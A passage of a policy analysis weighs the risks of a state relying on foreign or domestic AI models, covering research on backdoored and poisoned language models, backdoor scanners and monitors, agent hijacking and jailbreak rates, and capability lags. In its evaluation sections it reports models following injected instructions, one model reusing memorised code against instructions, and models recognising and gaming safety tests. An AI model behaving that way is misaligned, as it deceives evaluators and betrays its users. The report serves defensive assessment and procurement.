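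Even so, the result means the staff can't set qD, the domestic model's chance of compromise, at zero. A few hundred poisoned pages may be enough to compromise a model, and training a bigger model on more text may not weaken their effect.

The same pages would probably reach foreign developers too, in which case they would hardly affect the choice. Suppose poisoned web text adds one percentage point to both qF and qD in the earlier example, where the models' values are 100 and 80 and the harm is 300. The foreign model loses 4 points of expected value and the domestic one 3.8. The poisoning would count against the domestic model if its laboratory filters data less carefully, or if the rival targets sources that few other developers use.

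### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A state that builds on a foreign base model may not be able to remove anything harmful in it through further training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that behaved normally until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then trained them with methods that developers use to make models safe. The hidden behaviour survived a range of these methods, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that one method, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could teach it to hide its trigger better.

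Later results are a little more encouraging. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German and then continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied between the three cases they tried, and they drew no general rule. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised method, which trains a model against disturbances in its internal activity, was better at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

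Researchers have also tried to switch off the parts of a model that produce hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger changed the language of the answer. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, which a state building on a foreign base model would not.

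IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme on hidden behaviour in AI in 2020 and later extended it to removing such behaviour. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that removing hidden behaviour completely without damaging normal performance is still unsolved. Defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that a model is clean. Until that changes, the staff should assume that a domestic model built on a foreign base keeps most of the base's risk.

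### What cryptography rules out

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that the company could build in a secret way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, and that the bank could not discover this by testing. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. However many applications the bank tried, finding even one that the backdoored model treats differently from one without a backdoor would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

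This result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that the tester can query the model but cannot look inside it, as is the case for a state using an ally's closed model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result about testers who hold the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network, neither of which is a modern language model. In these cases, the company can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training uses, so an auditor who checked every document in the training data would find nothing wrong.

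Both results assume that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Cryptographers widely accept such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The results also show only that a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor, and many real backdoors might be much easier to find.

A customer could avoid the problem by requiring the trainer to prove that it followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could work for a customer who only rents computing power. They leave open the harder case of a customer who also buys the developer's expertise, as a state does when it buys a foreign model. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable some backdoors, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

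#### Where the proof stops

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, shows a limit on what attackers can achieve through poisoned data. It considers attackers whose only influence is how they label the training examples as triggers or ordinary inputs. For the attack to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs should set off the backdoor. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could therefore learn the same rule by the same method. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

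Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule could be learned through training, the poisoned models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Both sides scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the rule was chosen to resist learning. Tests of three backdoor attacks from earlier research found no consistent gap between attacker and defender.

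This would help the air-defence staff only if they already had examples of the trigger. They might have some after an incident, but probably not when they are deciding whether to buy. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing tool that searches a model for triggers. The tool worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases and usually failed when it required ten phrases together.

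Together, the two proofs show why it matters who trained the model. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor needs something more than poisoned labels, such as control of the weights or of the randomness in training. One team has already built such backdoors into the weights of transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A developer has control of the weights and training, as does a disloyal employee with enough access, but an outsider who can only place text on the web does not. Testing therefore gives the least assurance about a model that the rival has trained.

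### What detection tools have found

The IARPA programme compared two main ways of searching a finished model for backdoors. One is to look for statistical oddities in the weights. This is fast, but Reese and colleagues report that it is much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become too faint. The other, trigger inversion, is to work backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

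Neither has solved the problem for large language models, which accept an enormous range of inputs. A trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues write that such attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

They also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model that has always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an enemy who discovers such a shortcut could exploit it much like a backdoor. This is another reason why qD is above zero. These weaknesses also make test results harder to interpret, since a strange response to a particular input may result from sabotage or from an accident of training.

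#### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger in advance. It first gets the model to repeat pieces of its training data, because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It then searches those pieces for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its answers unusually predictable.

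Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that always produce the same answer, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If that detection rate held for the staff's model, a pass would lower a suspected 5 per cent chance of such a backdoor to about 0.6 per cent.

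There is little reason to think the scanner's detection result would hold for the air-defence backdoor. Microsoft warns that triggers are harder to reconstruct when the response varies, and this backdoor would produce a differently worded plan each time, with only the direction of the error staying the same. The false-alarm figure is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a one in eighteen chance of clearing all thirteen clean models tested.

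Microsoft also found that part of a trigger, sometimes a single fragment, often activates a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also worked. Testers could therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the exact phrase. But not every backdoor responds this way. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the further-trained models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger.

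#### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, so they questioned whether scanners can rely on memorised examples. In their method, they take a second model that they believe is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The two models then diverge on prompts that contain the trigger or come close to it, and a person reads the prompts with the largest differences to work out the hidden behaviour.

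The method was tested on eight backdoored models, using 518 groups of ten prompts. It was scored on how well it ranked the relevant groups ahead of the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random ordering. An attacker who knew about the method and trained the model to evade it could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, although only one form of evasion was tested.

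Of the eight models, the one most like the air-defence case slanted its answers only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions stood out from ordinary ones by 4.8 standard deviations, against 3.0 for near misses. That gap was the smallest among the eight models, so subtle bias that depends on context may be the hardest kind to identify precisely.

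The air-defence staff would have two practical difficulties with this method. They would need a clean model for comparison, so they must already trust one. They would also need test prompts close to a trigger they don't know. Haselhorst and colleagues used a general set of prompts but added a few groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. A general collection might well contain nothing like an unusual call sign in radar data.

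The method can also detect political slant. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it ranked politically sensitive prompts higher than chance would, scoring 0.30 or 0.54 depending on how the researchers measured the difference, compared with 0.16 for random ordering. Such a result shows that a model handles certain subjects unusually, but not whether the developer meant to harm foreign users, meant only to satisfy censors at home, or did not intend the behaviour.

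#### Watching the model in use

Staff who fail to find a backdoor's trigger beforehand may still be able to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple monitors detected from a model's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99 per cent on a measure where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect separation, some without any example of the trigger. The researchers had built the backdoored models themselves, and a monitor might do worse on models built by someone else.

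False alarms matter more here than in a single inspection before purchase. If a warning post handles 10,000 messages a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred, the crew will get a hundred false alarms a day and will probably soon start ignoring them.

Monitoring has to cover what a model does as well as what it writes. *SilentCall* (2026) studied open-weight agents (models that can operate other software) that secretly send data out when the system's date is in 2026. Testers who ran such an agent only under an earlier date would not have seen it do this. *SilentCall* also describes an experiment by Zhang and Pei in which two widely known protective programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop agents from leaking users' information.

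Most of these tools need the model's weights. Microsoft says its scanner cannot examine a model that users reach only through the developer's service. The staff could run the scanner on their own model or on an ally's or rival's open-weight model, but for an ally's closed model they would have to rely on the developer's tests.

### Why feasibility does not give a frequency

The published results for Microsoft's scanner cover 54 models, 41 of which had backdoors. That proportion comes from Microsoft's test design, so it is not evidence of how common backdoors are. Researchers need to know which models are compromised to score a detection tool, so they usually make the compromised ones themselves.

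Experiments can show that an attack is possible and how often a particular tool catches it, but not how often states plant backdoors in models that other states use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's warning that hostile actors are already poisoning training data is evidence that some try, but it gives no rate.

Scanning real models would help a little. If an agency scanned 1,000 public models with a tool that detects 88 per cent of simple backdoors and found none, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.3 per cent of such models contain a simple backdoor. It would learn almost nothing about the kinds of backdoor the tool misses.

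Even a reliable average could mislead the air-defence staff, because a rival has much more reason to attack the model that a neighbour's air force has just chosen than to attack public models at random. The staff therefore have to base qF and qD on what they know about the two specific models they are comparing.

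## Tests comparing models of different origin

Nobody can tell the air-defence staff how often states plant backdoors, but evaluators have measured how much more the strongest models can do, which is the capability gap in the break-even formula. They have also measured how easily an outsider can manipulate each model, and a model that outsiders can manipulate has a higher chance of compromise.

Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test Chinese models. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and sometimes tests models together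 with CAISI.

Most of these tests compare American models with Chinese ones, so a state learns more from them about its ally's and rival's models than about its own. Woodward and Rogoyski's index gives a rough idea of where a domestic model would stand. If American and Chinese models fill the top fifty places, the best model from Europe or anywhere else ranks fifty-first or lower.

### The gap depends on the subject

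In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The two countries' models did about equally well on questions about science and general knowledge, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. But on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 74 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

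Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released that November, was only a modest improvement. CAISI found that it also solved 40 per cent of Cybench. It fixed 56 per cent of real software faults in another test, against 67 per cent for Opus 4. But it answered 84 per cent of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5's 87, and narrowly beat every American model in the comparison on one of two mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on seven of the eight tests. A staff that insisted on holding the weights and accepted only an ally's model therefore gave up some capability at that time.

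The same pattern appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. The table compares some of its scores with those of three closed American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected users.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
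| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models answer nearly every science and mathematics question correctly, so those tests hardly distinguish them any more. On the programming and hacking tests, the best American score is roughly two to three times GLM-5.2's. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A foreign air force that bought the ordinary commercial versions would get more refusals and therefore less use from them.

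Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in cyber capability with the strongest American models in July 2026 but did not close it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on an attack against a simulated company network of about twenty computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. Given 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

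Those results are preliminary. The institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on the browser test alone because the model's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

### How many months behind

Evaluators often express the gap as a lag in months. CAISI estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves, then looks for the first American model with the same ability. Using this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. In the test results that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro seemed only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them used tasks that were not public, so developers were unlikely to have trained their models on them. A buyer who relies on a developer's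 own figures could therefore underestimate the gap considerably.

Other groups compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of where the models were made. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes UK AISI's comparison, which used 70 short hacking tasks and a few simulated networks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a comparison by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, of the length of task that models can complete. Two sources give estimates for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives NIST's, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Epoch's.

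| Published | Estimate by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight with closed models, short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight with closed models, simulated networks | About 7 months |
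| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight with closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | NIST | GLM-5.3 with American models, cyber | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

NIST and Epoch probably disagree less about GLM-5.3 than the table suggests. Epoch placed it between closed models from March and April 2026 and counted back from October. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives a lag of four to five months, close to NIST's figure. A model falls further behind every month after its release, so a staff should measure the lag as of the day it expects to use the model.

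UK AISI found that the cyber lag, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had shrunk. Epoch AI's general index shows no such narrowing, with an average lag of three months in an earlier estimate and four in the later one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues, in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The evidence supports that for GLM-5.3 when it was new. In Anthropic's tests, as The Straits Times reports them, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. The newest closed models are well ahead of both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular, and GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen in a similar but not identical test.

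Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The top score on Epoch's general index was 169 in late October. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

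#### The lag for a model the state can run

Most of these comparisons assume that the user can run the largest open-weight models. Mozilla's main figures come from models hosted on another company's machines, and there the best open-weight model was only three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index. The best model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 behind. Mozilla campaigns for open models and calls its report partly advocacy, so it had no reason to exaggerate how far the smaller models trail.

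A national data centre might run a model close to Kimi K3, while a mobile command post might have one server. The gap at the command post would then be about three times as large as in the headline comparison, so the air-defence staff can expect less value from a fallback model on site.

### From months to lost usefulness

A lag in months has to be converted into a difference in value before it can be used in the break-even formula. A simple conversion uses the speed of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of hacking tasks, in which the length of task that models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubled every 5.7 months. Open-weight models also trailed by 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long. At that rate, a model that lags by m months can handle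 tasks 2^(−m/5.7) times as long as the leader's, which is about 61 per cent as long for a lag of four months and 38 per cent for eight.

In the same study, the length of the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it read and write five times as much text on each task. At the usual rate of progress, models would take about ten months to improve that much. A staff with a weaker model and plenty of computing power might make up part of the gap by letting it work longer, though the weaker model may not benefit as much from the extra work.

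Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a domestic developer can match the previous year's models, as Woodward and Rogoyski think a determined state can, its model would be about 14 points behind. At that rate, a four-month lag should produce a gap of under 5 points, but Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models. Closed models improve in jumps, and the first to pass a given score may pass it by several points. It is therefore safer to use a measured gap in points than to estimate one from a lag in months and the average rate of improvement.

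#### Hard tasks and routine ones

The success rates of a stronger and a weaker model differ most on tasks that the weaker model can do only sometimes. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). The table applies this ratio to tasks of different difficulty.

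| Task | Model at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level | Model at GPT-5.5's level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2% | 22% | 20 points |
| Hard | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Routine | 98% | 99.9% | 2 points |

Suppose the trusted model is at the lower level and the foreign one at the higher, and the staff value each model by the number of tasks it gets right out of a hundred. If a compromised model does 300 points of harm on the same scale and the trusted model is certain not to be compromised, the break-even probability that the foreign model is compromised is about 11 per cent for the hard tasks and 0.5 per cent for the routine ones. CAISI's single scale hides differences between subjects, so these numbers illustrate the general pattern rather than the value of any particular model.

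Much document work is fairly routine. Both models can summarise a maintenance report, and a clerk who finds a mistake in the weaker one's summary loses a few minutes. The near-equal scores on science questions suggest that a lag of several months matters little for such work. But when researchers at Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as analysing data, designing graphics and drafting short research articles, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, on which the closed models did best. No model reliably met the researchers' standards. Epoch set few tasks and allowed one attempt at each, but these tasks resemble a staff officer's work more closely than science questions do.

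In cyber defence, the opponent's model matters as much as the defender's. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A defender whose model takes longer to find and fix the same flaw may be too late, even if the model's work is otherwise good.

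A lead of a few months can be valuable for the same reason. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 made similar skills available to everyone that August. Attackers can use the strongest open-weight model, so a state that defends its networks with a domestic model a year behind the leaders would be at a disadvantage against an attacker using a free one. Air-defence planning falls between the two kinds of work, since an opponent will test the plan, but officers have time to improve it first.

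### Hijacking

Agents often read material that strangers wrote. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and the model follows them instead of the user's. An enemy could try this on the air-defence staff by planting instructions in a message he expects them to intercept.

In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful programs and gave away passwords. Cybernews adds that attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send the fraudulent emails in 48 per cent of trials but never succeeded with GPT-5.

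GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, did not share this weakness, which suggests that Chinese origin did not cause it. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software that kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. For that test, CAISI ran the closed models with all their developers' protective software and the open-weight models with none added. Some of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed models may therefore come from that software, and a state could build similar protections around a model it hosts.

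No developer has solved the problem of hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, some far more often than others, and the more capable models were not uniformly safer. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. Judging by origin would have rightly steered a buyer away from DeepSeek in 2025, but it would have led the buyer to expect the wrong result from GLM-5.2.

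A successful hijack counts as compromise in the break-even formula, because the staff would unknowingly be acting on an enemy's instructions. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of containing a backdoor and an independent 5 per cent chance of being hijacked during an attack, the chance of compromise is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 per cent. This is above the 5 per cent break-even point in the earlier example.

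The staff should apply the same test to the domestic model, whose developer may have had little practice in resisting such attacks. Keeping that model secret would give only limited protection. In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones too, so an enemy could develop an attack on a public model and then try it on the secret one.

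### Slant, refusals and military tasks

CAISI also measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Its evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party claims as the American models. TechRepublic reports that in one set of questions DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims 5 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, while the American models did so 2 to 3 per cent of the time.

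The contrast between languages was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's, but they show that a buyer who tests a model in only one language can miss most of its slant. If the air-defence staff's analysts work with Chinese sources in Chinese, they should test the model in Chinese. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so the slant was in the model itself and self-hosting would not have removed it.

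The score counts only agreement with Chinese positions, so it cannot detect a slant towards American ones. A medium-sized state might care about both, for instance if its ally prefers one side in a border dispute. Questions about Party doctrine also don't test whether the model would underrate a military exercise. The state would have to write its own questions, based on its disputes and past crises, and put them to every candidate model in each working language.

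CAISI counts it against a model if it answers malicious requests, but a military buyer may want a model that rarely refuses. In CAISI's tests, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. These findings are worrying for the public because criminals can use the same models. But an officer asking about weapons needs a model that will answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so most often in EdgeRunner's test. If the staff control who can use the model, weak safeguards do them little harm, but a weakness to hijacking is still dangerous because it lets the enemy make requests.

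Claims about military usefulness often rest on civilian tests. In *Red Lines* (Chinese translation in Huxiu, 2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by 3 to 12 months. It judges that the leading Chinese models can already help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, although high power demands and slow responses have limited their use. Part of its evidence is that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 came within 5 to 10 percentage points of American models on benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. A model that is good at repairing software may not be good at placing missile batteries. The staff could check by giving each model a few dozen old exercises and having officers grade the plans without knowing which model wrote them.

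### How far to trust the scores

CAISI tests a rival country's models for the US government, and its parent, the Commerce Department, treats the results as a case for American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to the air-defence staff's country. Anthropic, which tested GLM-5.3, competes for customers with the model's developer, Z.ai.

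These interests are a reason to check the results, though CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that it was running their models properly. Outsiders cannot repeat its private tests, but publishing them would let developers train on the answers.

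Evaluators in other countries provide further evidence. UK AISI found a similar pattern in cyber tasks, although it works closely with CAISI. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and found it more than twice as good at writing attack code as the previous version, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). A medium-sized state could ask such an institute to test an American model and a Chinese one side by side.

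Even an impartial evaluator can misread a good score. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory, against instructions, and used it to reach correct answers. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed this disobedience, which matters more to an armed force than to most customers. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. A model that can tell tests from real work might behave better in tests, whichever country it comes from.

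None of these scores is good evidence about backdoors. A rushed developer can release a model that is easy to hijack without planting a backdoor, while a developer who has planted one has every reason to make the model score well, since nobody would install it otherwise. If weak security is equally common in models with and without backdoors, finding it should not change the staff's estimate of the risk of a backdoor. A clean result should not change that estimate either, because CAISI's hijacking attempts and exam questions would set off a hidden trigger only by luck. GLM-5.2's perfect record against known attacks is a good reason to lower the estimated risk of hijacking, but not the estimated risk of a backdoor.

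## Recorded cases of lost access

Unlike successful backdoors, withdrawals leave a public record. The table lists three recent ones and a fourth that China has proposed.

| Case | Trigger | Notice | Duration | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | None | 14 days for some American users of Mythos 5, 19 days for Fable 5 | Both models, for every customer |
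| Anthropic's products at the Pentagon, 2026 | A dispute over limits on military use | Months of negotiation | Still in force in November 2026 | Pentagon work, including work by contractors |
| Microsoft's services to an Israeli unit, 2025 | A newspaper report about surveillance | About six weeks of public review | Open-ended | Some cloud storage and AI services |
| Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | Beijing's concern about misuse and national security | A public draft | Not yet in force | The weights of some future models |

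### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations that defend computer networks.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), said the company now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time,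 so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

#### The reason and the objection

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

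Anthropic objected that this was not unusual. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no leading developer could release anything new. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and open legal process.

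The administration blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the company had refused to fix the weakness and that the government wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as the company fixed it (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time of the order. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but customers would have lost the models whichever was right.

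The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used a procedure for telling a single company, in confidence, that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Commerce cited covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to all foreigners. The article also questions whether answering a question counts as exporting a model, because the user never sees the weights. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Even an ally with a good legal case could have been without the models for as long as the controls lasted.

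No other department had to consider how the order would harm allies. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

#### What allies lost

By June, Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of critical infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The organisations used Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did. Australia's signals intelligence agency had negotiated access to Mythos for this purpose, but the order made no exception for close allies.

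Parts of America's National Security Agency (NSA) lost Mythos 5 too. The agency's red teams, which attack its networks to find weak points, had been authorised to use it through Project Glasswing. One person told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. Other customers could turn to Anthropic's previous models, so most users lost a few months of AI progress rather than all access to AI.

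Users who lost access to Anthropic's models might not have solved the problem by switching to another American developer, because the US government can restrict both suppliers at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

#### How access returned

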